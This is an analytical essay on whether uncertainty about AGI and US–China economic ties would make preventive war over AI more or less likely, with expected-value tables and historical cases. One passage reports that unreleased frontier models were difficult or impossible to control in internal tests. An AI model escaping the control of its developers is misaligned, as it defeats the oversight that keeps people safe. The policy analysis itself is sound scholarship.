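*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences between AI and nuclear weapons that these works cite most often would all make a trigger for attack harder to recognise. AI is software, it changes very fast, and private companies lead its development. Outsiders find it hard to monitor, and countries disagree about how dangerous it is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons. Some of the works suggest tracking advanced chips as inspectors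 track uranium. But chips give off no radiation, and tracking them helps less once someone has released a trained model.

One writer whom Hatz discusses is more hopeful and thinks governments could verify an AI treaty about as well as past nuclear ones if they focused on hardware and prepared early. But that would require cooperation, and a government planning an attack would have to rely on spies and satellites.

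Visible steps did not always give a clear picture of nuclear programmes. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that they had rushed largely because of mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. A visible step makes an attack easier to time and justify, but leaders still have to want to attack. The United States seriously considered an attack to stop China from getting the bomb, but let it test its first one in 1964.

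### No agreed threshold for AGI

Analysts disagree about what it would mean for a rival to reach AGI, which makes it an unclear trigger for an attack. RAND and Perry World House commissioned the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and its editors did not ask contributors to use a common definition. Sarah Kreps's chapter defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields, which she expected in 15 to 30 years. RAND (2025) and the Centre for Future Generations require only that AI match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. They consider 2030 to 2040 plausible and an earlier date possible.

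Some researchers think AGI is already here. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose title describes the evidence that AI already has human-level intelligence as "clear". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar claim in the magazine *Noema* in 2023.

| Source | What AI must do | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- |
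| Chen and colleagues | Show human-level intelligence | Already reached |
| Brundage | Do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people | End of 2027 |
| RAND and the Centre for Future Generations | Match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030–2040, perhaps earlier |
| 2023 survey of AI experts | Outperform people on nearly all tasks | Even odds by 2047 |
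| Kreps | Reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields | 2040–2055 |

If Chen and colleagues are right, AI has already passed the threshold for AGI, and no government treated that as a reason for war. This is only mildly reassuring, because AI had not yet overturned the balance of power, and a rival would fear a system that could do so whether or not anyone called it AGI. Still, it suggests that a declaration that AGI had arrived would first lead to a dispute among experts.

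AI has also become more capable through a succession of releases, with no single leap that everyone recognised. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend and five points ahead of the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, five points represent about four months of progress. A rival would have good reason to study a gain of that size but little reason to start a war over it. No score on the index marks the point where a model becomes AGI or gives its owner dominance.

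Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that even superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields. A system might be far ahead of people in mathematics but much less useful in biology or strategic decisions, where causes are hard to separate and chance matters. Oscar Delaney of IAPS adds that reaching superintelligence a week early would not bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capability. A developer could also expand its computing capacity and training runs gradually, so that no single increase prompted a rival to intervene.

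### Triggers that leaders might invent

Leaders who want a trigger for an attack can choose an observable sign and decide that it marks the point of no return, even if experts have not agreed that it does.

A giant data centre is the easiest target to see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that training the strongest models takes many thousands of advanced chips, which probably makes the work visible to rivals for now. Analysts can also estimate the activity at a site from its electricity use. But any fixed threshold for the size of a suspicious site soon goes out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a dangerous model needed 90,000 chips today, it would need 30,000 next year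 and 10,000 the year after. A government watching only for the largest sites might miss the one training a dangerous model, or bomb one that was serving ordinary customers.

A state-run project would reveal more about a rival's intentions. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, according to Rendall and colleagues. If Washington created one, Beijing would almost certainly notice its budget and its recruitment of leading researchers. But the project might launch years before it produced results. The launch would give China a reason to begin spying or sabotage at once, but no obvious reason to go to war so soon.

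Self-improving AI is closest to what rivals fear, and the defenders of mutual assured AI malfunction want governments to treat fully autonomous AI research as intolerable. Delaney calls the line between this and other AI research fuzzy. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, while people still direct much of the research. A rival would have to decide whether the danger began when people did a tenth of the work, a hundredth or none, and would need access to the laboratory's records to know how much they still did.

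Some analysts want the United States to decide in advance what would trigger an intervention. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which raised the possibility of strikes on Chinese data centres, recommends tracking performance thresholds and holding an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes this as a call for drills. The CNAS report divides the race into phases, such as one state being on the cusp of AGI or one state alone having it, but accepts that these phases might blur together if AGI's arrival is neither a single event nor observable.

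An exercise might show officials that they could not agree on when to act. It might also leave them with a numerical threshold in a plan, which is easier to act on in a crisis than a general worry. If a government had announced the threshold publicly, it would be under more pressure to act when the rival crossed it, because doing nothing would make its next warning less believable.

Like Hendrycks and Khoja, Delaney thinks a vague line can deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nothing would happen. A vague threat also carries less risk of war than a precise threshold, because the government that made it remains free to do nothing.

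False alarms are likely whichever sign leaders choose. The R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, caused panic in the West, although *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* finds evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. Several analysts responded by calling for export controls, so even a perceived breakthrough led them to think first of measures short of war.

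### How a gradual rise could still run out of time

A government can conclude that it is losing its chance to attack even without a dramatic event. Suppose the rival's chance of dominance rises steadily while better protection makes an attack less likely to work. As in the first section, the government would lose 100 units if the rival became dominant, and war would bring an expected loss of 15.

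| Year | Chance of rival's dominance | Chance that an attack works | Net gain from attacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 60% | −3.0 |
| 1 | 40% | 48% | +4.2 |
| 2 | 60% | 36% | +6.6 |
| 3 | 80% | 24% | +4.2 |
| 4 | 100% | 12% | −3.0 |

No single event marks any of the years in the table, but attacking is worthwhile only in the middle of the period. Leaders who could see the whole table would know that year 2 was their best opportunity to attack and that by year 4 they would have none. This example is the strongest reply to the claim that a war needs a visible trigger.

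Real leaders would not have the table, and they would have a reason to delay because the figures change slowly around year 2. Waiting another six months would leave them only 0.6 units worse off. A president who doubted the estimates, or hoped that negotiations would succeed, could reasonably put off the decision, then do the same six months later. A gradual rise therefore makes it easy to miss the best moment, although a more fearful leader might decide early that the trend was clear enough.

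Delaney thinks the pace of AI progress affects whether China would see the danger in time. If progress were very fast, the United States might gain a decisive advantage before China noticed. If it were slow, the United States might never gain one. The risk of attack is greatest in between, when an intelligence explosion lasts months or a few years.

### Jumps that outsiders cannot see

Public scores cover only the models that developers make available. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that rapid advances in areas including mathematics, cybersecurity and AI research had made these models difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests.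 People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

If the companies did that, rivals would lose their most convenient measure of American progress. Epoch's index might level off while the strongest models kept improving. If the Chinese government then learned the truth from a spy, it would find out about a year of progress in one day, and gradual improvement would look like a sudden jump.

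Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That was about two years of ordinary progress from one idea. A similar discovery would need no new data centre, so satellites would not detect it.

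Secrecy has limits, though. Dozens of people knew about the unreleased models, and a reporter found out about them. Anthropic had already publicly shown some of their power when one of its mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz reviews, notes that Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos and expects important AI ideas to leak at a similar rate. China would be more likely to have partial and conflicting reports than no warning.

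### Whether poor visibility deters an attack

A government that does not know what to strike has less reason to attack. The rival might have copies of its best model at sites the attacker does not know about, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. The effect of not knowing when to strike is less certain.

The LessWrong essay *towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight, and that unclear thresholds increase the pressure to strike early. Kreps similarly argues in the 2025 collection that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's plans and confronted each other over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

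Those years support her claim that uncertainty leads to crises, but they give less support to the idea that it causes preventive war, since neither superpower attacked the other's nuclear programme, even while the Soviet arsenal was small. A government already convinced that it faces permanent subjugation may strike early rather than wait for proof, but one that only suspects this will probably want better evidence before risking its cities. Mazarr says that most reports on Chinese thinking describe experts who see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of strategic defeat. While that remains true, the lack of a clear threshold should favour waiting.

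Kreps's remedy is faster and more open development, with published test results and information about computing and energy use. That would reduce mistakes, but the same information could help an attacker. China would have less to fear if it could see that it was six months behind and keeping pace. But if the information showed that the gap was widening every month, and which data centre was responsible, China would have a reason to attack and would know what to strike.

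On balance, poor visibility probably makes preventive war less likely, because most governments need a strong case before they attack a nuclear power. It also makes any attack that does happen more likely to be a mistake.

### Events that would create a real trigger

The nearest equivalent to starting the Osiraq reactor would be a known date after which an attack could no longer work. Suppose the United States were close to automating AI research and planned to move its main computers to hardened, scattered sites by the end of the year. China would then have until the end of the year to attack. Moving the computers makes war less attractive once the work is finished, but it could tempt a rival to attack before then. A government could reduce this danger by starting early, before its rival was frightened, and by spreading the work over many sites with no single completion date.

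Deploying a system that threatened the rival's nuclear forces would also give the rival a deadline for attacking, especially if the system depended on satellites whose launches everyone could watch. Stolen laboratory records might do the same if they showed that AI was doing research without people and that a year's progress now took a month. Such records would be better evidence than any benchmark, though leaders would have to trust the spy who supplied them. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold that forced a government to confront the possibility of strategic defeat could change his assessment.

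If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, neither would need such a trigger. Delaney thinks an attack on American AI facilities would then seem much less outlandish, and China would already have accepted many of the risks that deterred it in peacetime. Such an attack would widen an existing war, and fear of AGI might be only one of several reasons for it.

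## Whether uncertainty about AGI restrains leaders or alarms them

Without a clear trigger, leaders would have to decide whether to go to war while knowing little about what AGI could do, how soon it would arrive or how close their rival was to it. In *Heeding the Risks*, published by RAND, Mueller accepts that this uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

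### Why doubt favours waiting

A leader can picture the harm an attack would cause. People would die, markets would fall, and the rival would probably hit back within days. The loss the attack is meant to prevent is only a forecast about a technology that may not work as feared. A government can usually wait and still attack later, but it cannot undo an attack. Frelinger and Mueller apply similar reasoning to policy in general, and want the United States to keep as many long-term options open as it can, whatever course AGI takes.

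Leaders would also be unsure of their own forces. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon expects AGI to speed up the hacking of military systems, which should weaken confidence in almost any complex operation. When equipment fails, a commander may not know whether an enemy hacked it or it broke on its own. Fearon thinks this uncertainty could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides share it. The situation would be more dangerous if one side could clear every intrusion from its own networks while disabling its rival's.

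Formal research gives the argument some support. Most models of the commitment problem assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub 2017) instead assumes that states must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and that they keep revising their estimates. The commitment problem still causes wars in this model, but fewer than earlier models predicted. A state that suddenly gains an advantage is less likely to exploit it by attacking. The paper's tests on past power shifts and wars support the model. RAND found that the most likely attacker is a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI, and such a state would be less tempted to attack if it did not know how long its lead would last.

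### Disbelief in superintelligence

Leaders may also hold back because they do not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues raise two doubts: policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and nuclear powers would hardly fight over seemingly harmless activity. These doubts affect different terms of the attack inequality. Disbelief lowers *p*, the probability leaders assign to the rival's dominance. The harmless appearance of AI research raises *C*, the cost of attacking, because a leader who bombed a data centre would have to explain to voters and allies what the people inside had done wrong.

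Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a reason to think that leaders might take the risk anyway. But in 1962 the Kennedy administration had photographs of Soviet missile sites that it could show the United Nations, and it still chose a naval blockade over an air strike. Leaders who suspected that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself could not show this with a photograph.

Some disbelief is well informed. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if people cannot currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right about probability, but a defence minister would still struggle to tell a president exactly what the rival would soon be able to do.

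### How suspicion of a hidden shift can cause war

Uncertainty is more alarming when it comes from secrecy. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from governments' decisions to invest in their militaries, not from economic growth. If rivals could see every such investment, their threat to attack would deter it and there would be no war. But a government that can hide an investment may be tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact, and rivals who know this may attack on suspicion.

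A simple game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a state would lose 50 units if its rival secretly armed, but could prevent this by fighting a war in which it would lose 15. The rival would arm if the state never attacked, but would gain nothing by arming if the state always attacked. In the stable outcome, the rival arms 30 per cent of the time and the state sometimes attacks. At that rate, the state's expected loss from waiting (0.3 × 50 = 15) equals its loss from war. Because the state cannot tell when the rival has armed, 70 per cent of its attacks hit a rival that has not armed.

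If war cost only 5 units, the rival would arm just 10 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the attacks would be mistakes. But if war cost 60 units, more than the loss it could prevent, the first state would never attack, however suspicious it was.

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than American intelligence agencies had thought. The inspectors left in 1998, so by 2002 American analysts had little new information and clearly remembered missing a hidden programme. Most agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In October President Bush said that the United States "cannot wait for the final proof".

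Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The Bush administration did not accept that this meant Iraq had none, and invaded. American investigators later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had added to the uncertainty, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction.

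Such errors can go in either direction. Friedman (2019) observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgements in international politics also tend to be the most subjective. Experts failed to foresee the Arab Spring and Brexit, and they overestimated the chance that Iraq was pursuing weapons of mass destruction. The Iraqi case suggests that a government caught by surprise once can later make the opposite mistake. A government that had missed one Chinese breakthrough in AI might later see another where none existed.

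Iraq is a less useful guide to war between the United States and China. It had no nuclear weapons, and the Bush administration expected to win quickly. The administration also had other reasons to remove Saddam Hussein, so it is debatable how far fear of a future bomb caused the war.

AGI also fits the theory imperfectly. A developer can hide an advance in AI, as Iraq once hid its nuclear work. But AI companies want to make money and their governments want economic growth, so a country is unlikely to abandon AI research because a rival threatens to attack. Such a threat is also hard to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. Openness could still prevent mistaken attacks, but it would not deter the investment itself, which is how Debs and Monteiro say it keeps the peace.

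### What the inequality says about uncertainty

If leaders had to make one final decision, uncertainty about *p*, the rival's chance of dominance, would make no difference to the inequality. Suppose a government thinks *p* is equally likely to be 10 or 50 per cent. With the first section's figures, the expected benefit of war is the average of 4 and 20 units, or 12. A government sure that *p* was 30 per cent would also expect a benefit of 12 units. The expected loss from war is 15 units, so neither government would attack.

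The government that was sure would never attack, but the uncertain one might do so later. It would wait for more information, and if it learned that the true figure was 50 per cent, it would attack for a net gain of 5 units. Uncertainty can therefore delay a war without preventing it, because a wide range of possible figures is more likely to include one that justifies an attack.

Some leaders might plan for the worst possibility instead of the average. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges officials to be ready to adapt their plans to events that could happen this decade, or even during the current presidential term. Preparing for a bad outcome is sensible, but it is different from treating it as certain. A leader who used the 50 per cent figure for every decision would expect war to bring 20 units of benefit and would attack.

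However, the nuclear risk is uncertain too. If it could be anywhere from 2 to 15 per cent, a leader who also assumed the worst about it would expect to lose 5 + 0.15 × 200 = 35 units from war, and would not attack. On these figures, worst-case thinking favours war only if leaders apply it to the rival's AI but not to the nuclear risk.

The other source of alarm is the size of the loss. If *L* is large enough, even a small *p* can justify an attack. The table gives the smallest chance of the rival's dominance that would justify one, with nuclear war still counted as a loss of 200 units. The row for a weak state assumes that the attack is certain to work, carries no nuclear risk and brings a loss of 1 unit. The other two rows use the earlier figures for a full war and a limited strike on data centres.

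| Attack | Dominance costs 100 units | 200 units | 1,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On a weak state without nuclear weapons | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Full war with a nuclear rival | 37.5% | 18.8% | 3.8% |
| Limited strike on a nuclear rival | 30% | 15% | 3% |

A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 units is enough to justify attacking a weak state, which is why suspicion was so dangerous for Iraq. Attacking a nuclear power to prevent the same loss is justified only if the chance is at least 30 per cent. Leaders would attack on a chance of 3 or 4 per cent only if they thought the rival's dominance would be five times as bad as nuclear war.

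Few leaders would think that about a loss of influence, or even of independence. They might if they expected the rival to lose control of a superintelligence that then killed everyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* lists both subjugation and threats to humanity among the fears that could lead a great power to attack. But a leader who feared a threat to humanity would also have reason to stop their own country's superintelligence projects, and racing to finish one would suggest that the fear was not very strong.

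### Whether the long wait or the speed is more dangerous

Sarah Kreps warns about the ambiguous years before AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Her warning builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst, so they build up their own forces and may strike before the rival grows stronger.

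Kreps thinks AI makes this problem worse because much of the progress is in private data, code and computing clusters. Companies also follow their own timetables, so a commercial decision could alarm a foreign government even if no official intended to.

She thinks faster and more open development would shorten the ambiguous period, and she expects AGI itself to help too. For example, leaders considering a blockade could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the move and how it might respond. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on which actions were likely to cause escalation.

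Miles Brundage, by contrast, considers speed itself the danger. Whether a faster race is safer depends on how much it raises the annual risk of war. If that risk were 0.5 per cent, ten ambiguous years would carry a 4.9 per cent chance of war. If development took only two years, an annual risk of almost 2.5 per cent would produce the same total. In this example, Kreps's remedy would reduce the overall risk of war only if the annual risk rose less than about fivefold.

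Whether uncertainty about AGI restrains leaders or alarms them probably depends on whether a fast race could also be open. Brundage presents some evidence that it could not. AI companies sometimes used to hold back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they were typically giving outside testers only days or weeks to examine them. Kreps accepts that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that keeps its own secret. She expects governments to disclose information in small, verifiable steps. The editors think the dispute will probably depend on how competitive pressure affects safety and openness.

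Kreps's argument for openness is more convincing than her argument for speed. A government that can see its rival's progress is less likely to attack because of a false rumour, whether AGI is two years away or twenty. Moving faster would leave governments less time to check such rumours. The worst combination would be a long period of secrecy followed by a sudden sprint, because governments would have built up years of suspicion by the time the most dangerous months began.

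Openness would be hard to arrange even if both governments wanted it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, explain that civilian and military AI often work the same way, so inspectors could tell them apart only by seeing a country's commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that would make military systems recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. This could calm fears that a rival was secretly turning civilian AI into weapons. It would do less to reassure a government that feared a rival's civilian system because that system was speeding up AI research.

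### What leaders have said and done

In Mueller's account, AI will lead to war only if AI, or the competition over it, makes leaders more interested in using force and they then decide that using force is a good idea. Both conditions depend on what leaders believe, so they could attack because they wrongly believe a rival is about to disarm them, or hold back because they wrongly believe AGI is ordinary software.

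Public statements are weak evidence of these beliefs, weaker than actions that require a government to give something up. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will stay ahead of China. A president could say this to please voters or investors, or to resist regulation, without believing that second place would mean subjugation.

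| What happened | Does it suggest a belief that AGI will be decisive? | Another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump said that whoever wins AI wins | Yes, but only weakly | The slogan appeals to voters and industry |
| Washington let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions | No | Officials may have valued the sales, or thought the chips not advanced enough to matter |
| The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open-weight models | No | Officials may have wanted American models to spread widely |
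| China did not openly behave as if it were racing to superintelligence | No | It may have kept its most important work secret |

The chip sales are the most informative evidence. A government that expected to lose its independence if China reached AGI first would be unlikely to sell China powerful chips for training AI. But Washington has kept other export controls, so its policy suggests that officials disagree or have several aims.

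Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are in a race to superintelligence, because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, while others may exaggerate the Chinese threat to win support for their industry. China might still start racing if it came to believe that the United States was.

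It is harder to tell what China's leaders believe. Mueller thinks they might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company, which would make the company's success less frightening. But Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers consistently treated Google DeepMind's achievement with AlphaGo, its Go-playing system, as part of American state power. The Pentagon has since awarded work to four leading American AI companies, with a ceiling of $200 million, which gives that view some support. These writers do not decide whether to go to war, but leaders may rely on their reports.

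The public evidence up to late 2026 suggests that both governments saw AI as very important, but it doesn't show that either expected to lose its sovereignty by coming second. It also reveals little about what they were preparing in secret.

### Whether to persuade leaders that AGI is decisive

In October 2025, Clark drew on RAND's findings to describe a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. If they convince leaders that AI will be enormously powerful, they may make an attack more likely. Alternatively, they could mostly avoid the subject and hope that AI brings stability once it arrives. Clark expects most people to call the second option crazy, but doesn't think this settles the matter.

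Not telling leaders about the danger of AGI is a poor way to prevent war, because they will still hear about AI progress from AI companies, intelligence agencies and the news. Leaders who learned about the danger late would have less time to protect data centres or negotiate with their rival, and they might distrust the advisers who had kept quiet.

Advisers also choose what to explain. Suppose they convince a president that the chance of China's dominance is 40 per cent instead of 10. With the first section's figures, the expected benefit of war rises from 4 units to 16, which is just enough to justify it. If they also explain that China could rebuild its programme after an attack, the president might lower the estimated chance that an attack would work from 40 to 20 per cent. The expected benefit would then be only 8 units, too little to justify war.

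The dilemma remains. An adviser may believe that the first country to reach AGI will keep a decisive lead and that a strike could stop a rival from getting there first. Telling the president this would make war more likely, but hiding it would deprive an elected government of information it needs. In the same issue of the newsletter, Clark wrote that "people should say what they think" about powerful AI, which suggests he leans towards candour. Advisers could reduce the danger by stating how confident they are and by describing ways to reduce the threat before they discuss force.

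### How to find out what leaders believe

Studies of past wars rarely measure leaders' expectations directly. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to predict how states' power would change. They found that a state was more likely to be attacked if the model predicted that its chance of winning a future war would rise. This supports the idea that expected power shifts cause wars, but the model's forecasts may differ from what leaders expected. Researchers could not easily build a similar model for AGI, because no country has yet gained power from it on the scale that pessimists fear.

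Budgets would be better evidence than speeches of what leaders expect from AGI. A government that expected AGI to settle the balance of power within three years would have little reason to keep funding weapons that take fifteen years to build. It would probably move that money into computing, protection for its nuclear forces or plans to disrupt its rival. If China kept investing in slow military projects while the United States pulled ahead in AI, that would suggest Chinese leaders expected to remain secure. A sudden change in both countries' spending, with no other crisis to explain it, would suggest their leaders feared for their security.

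Private records would be more direct evidence, especially if they showed how likely and how bad leaders thought a rival's dominance would be, and whether they considered force. Uncertainty would be restraining leaders if they asked for more intelligence whenever their advisers disagreed, and alarming them if they repeatedly adopted the most frightening estimate and asked for plans to attack.

Researchers could also test the question in exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI series, in which participants face a national security crisis involving advanced AI. Organisers could tell one group that a rival has a 30 per cent chance of dominance, and tell another that experts' estimates range from 10 to 50 per cent and average 30. If the group given the range chose force less often, that would support the case for restraint. The exercise would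 need to continue after the experts had settled on a figure, since some players who had waited might then decide to attack.

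## Whether economic ties make war too costly

Leaders can estimate the economic damage from a war more reliably than the harm a rival's AGI would do to their country. The United States and China trade goods worth more than half a trillion dollars a year, and each needs things from the other to build AI. A war would interrupt most of this trade, which raises *C*, the direct and economic cost of attacking.

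### Three ways trade might prevent war

The oldest argument is that war reduces income by forcing trading partners to find other, less profitable markets. Richard Cobden made this argument in the nineteenth century and Norman Angell in the early twentieth. *Economic Interdependence and the First World War* (Gartzke and Lupu 2011) recounts how later scholars refined it. Han Dorussen, for example, pointed out that a country loses little if it can easily find other buyers or suppliers. On that view, a small trade in something irreplaceable may restrain a government more than a large trade in a commodity like soybeans.

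Trade also creates domestic groups that oppose war. Etel Solingen argued in 1998 that trade helps these groups build coalitions across borders, and Paul Papayoanou argued in 1999 that business interests limit how far a leader can credibly confront a trading partner. But some groups benefit from hostility. Patrick McDonald thinks free trade promotes peace more reliably than trade in general, because tariffs strengthen protected industries that are more likely to support war.

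The third mechanism is signalling. High costs alone don't guarantee peace, because if both governments know that war would be expensive, each may press the other harder and expect it to give way. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer argue in *Investing in the Peace* (2001) that economic ties also let a government show that it cares about the outcome of a dispute, by accepting falling markets or lost exports during it. Its rival learns this without a fight, and the two can settle.

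Signalling is the least useful of the three for averting a preventive war over AGI. A costly tariff shows how much a government will bear today, but Beijing would fear what Washington might do years later with far more power, and a tariff cannot solve that commitment problem.

### What the statistics show

Several studies, including one by John Oneal and Bruce Russett covering 1950 to 1985, compared pairs of countries year by year and found less conflict where trade was large relative to their economies. Katherine Barbieri reached a different result in *Economic Interdependence* (1996), which covers 14,341 pair-years from 1870 to 1938, including 270 militarised disputes and 14 wars. After controlling for shared borders, democracy, relative strength and alliances, she found that close economic ties made disputes more likely, but she found no effect on wars.

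Fourteen wars are too few to reveal even a large effect. Suppose half the pair-years had close ties and those ties halved the risk of war. On average, about five of the wars would then be between closely tied pairs and nine between the rest. But even if ties made no difference, chance would produce five or fewer wars between closely tied pairs about a fifth of the time.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because companies that expect a conflict may stop trading in advance. In 2004, Omar Keshk and colleagues found stronger evidence that conflict reduces trade than that trade reduces conflict. In 2007, Michael Ward and colleagues accounted for geography and for links between disputes involving the same country, and found no relationship between trade and conflict. The statistics therefore give only modest support to the idea that trade prevents war, and they include very few pairs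 of nuclear powers.

### How far the two countries depend on each other

Trade between the United States and China came to $522.7 billion in the first ten months of 2026, 11 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese customs figures in Sputnik's *中国海关总署：今年前10个月中美贸易额同比增长11%* (2026). China sold the United States three times as much as it bought. But China's total trade grew faster, by 25.3 per cent to $6.523 trillion, according to Sputnik's English-language report on the same customs data. The American share of China's trade therefore fell from about 9 per cent to 8 per cent in a year.

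Investment is a weaker tie. American companies had direct investments of roughly $120 billion in China in 2024, and China held about $700 billion of US government bonds in late 2025, about half the 2013 peak. Washington could freeze those bonds in a war, as it froze Russia's reserves in 2022, which gives China a reason to avoid war but also a reason to sell the bonds before one starts.

Trade in AI supply chains often involves small sums, but substitutes are scarce. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It also refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in the magnets in motors, missiles and drones. China's rare-earth exports to all countries were worth only $82 million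 in October 2026, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). China exported $39.6 billion of chips that month, but losing the much smaller rare-earth trade could stop factories that make far more valuable goods.

China's main weakness is in advanced chips. American companies design the best ones, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced machines. Chinese developers have relied partly on American chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank quoted in The Straits Times, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

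### What a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's GDP by 16.7 per cent in the first year and America's by 6.7 per cent. World output would fall by about 10 per cent, or $10 trillion. A 2016 RAND study, *War with China*, estimated that a severe year-long conventional war would reduce China's GDP by 25 to 35 per cent and America's by 5 to 10 per cent. The two studies model different wars, and neither includes nuclear attacks.

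These losses are much larger than the trade between the two countries. China's exports to the United States amount to a little over 2 per cent of its economy. Most of the damage would come from interrupted shipping, missing chips, financial panic and lost trade with other countries.

Some trade might continue during a war, however. Mariya Grinberg shows in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (2021) that states often have good reason to trade with an enemy, and that this reason grows stronger the more their economies depend on each other. Grinberg concludes that economic ties could not prevent a conflict between the United States and China from escalating. A government that believed it would keep selling through neutral countries would expect to lose less trade.

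The table uses these estimates to show how large a permanent loss of income a rival's dominance would have to cause before it outweighed the economic cost of war. It assumes that the damage from war fades evenly over three years, so that a first-year loss of 16.7 per cent adds up to about a third of one year's income. It also assumes that leaders discount future income by 3 per cent a year and, as in the first section, that the rival has a 30 per cent chance of dominance and an attack has a 40 per cent chance of preventing it.

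| Estimate | First-year loss from war | Total loss, in years of income | Permanent annual loss that would outweigh it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg, China | 16.7% | 0.33 | 8% |
| Bloomberg, United States | 6.7% | 0.13 | 3% |
| RAND, China (midpoint) | 30% | 0.60 | 15% |
| RAND, United States (midpoint) | 7.5% | 0.15 | 4% |

People who expect AGI to be decisive fear losing much more than this. If China's leaders expect an American superintelligence to take away nearly all their country's power, as Delaney thinks they probably do, the prospect of even a terrible recession will not deter them. The table also suggests that economic ties restrain the United States less, since it would lose less in a war. RAND's work on monopolies implies that the United States is also the more likely attacker.

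If leaders expected a rival's AGI to bring only a commercial advantage, war would clearly cost too much. A rival's lead in AI that reduced China's income by 2 per cent each year would be a serious setback, but on any of these estimates a war to prevent it would cost more.

### The war of 1914

Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 although each was among the other's largest trading partners. Even scholars who think trade promotes peace have usually treated the First World War as an exception.

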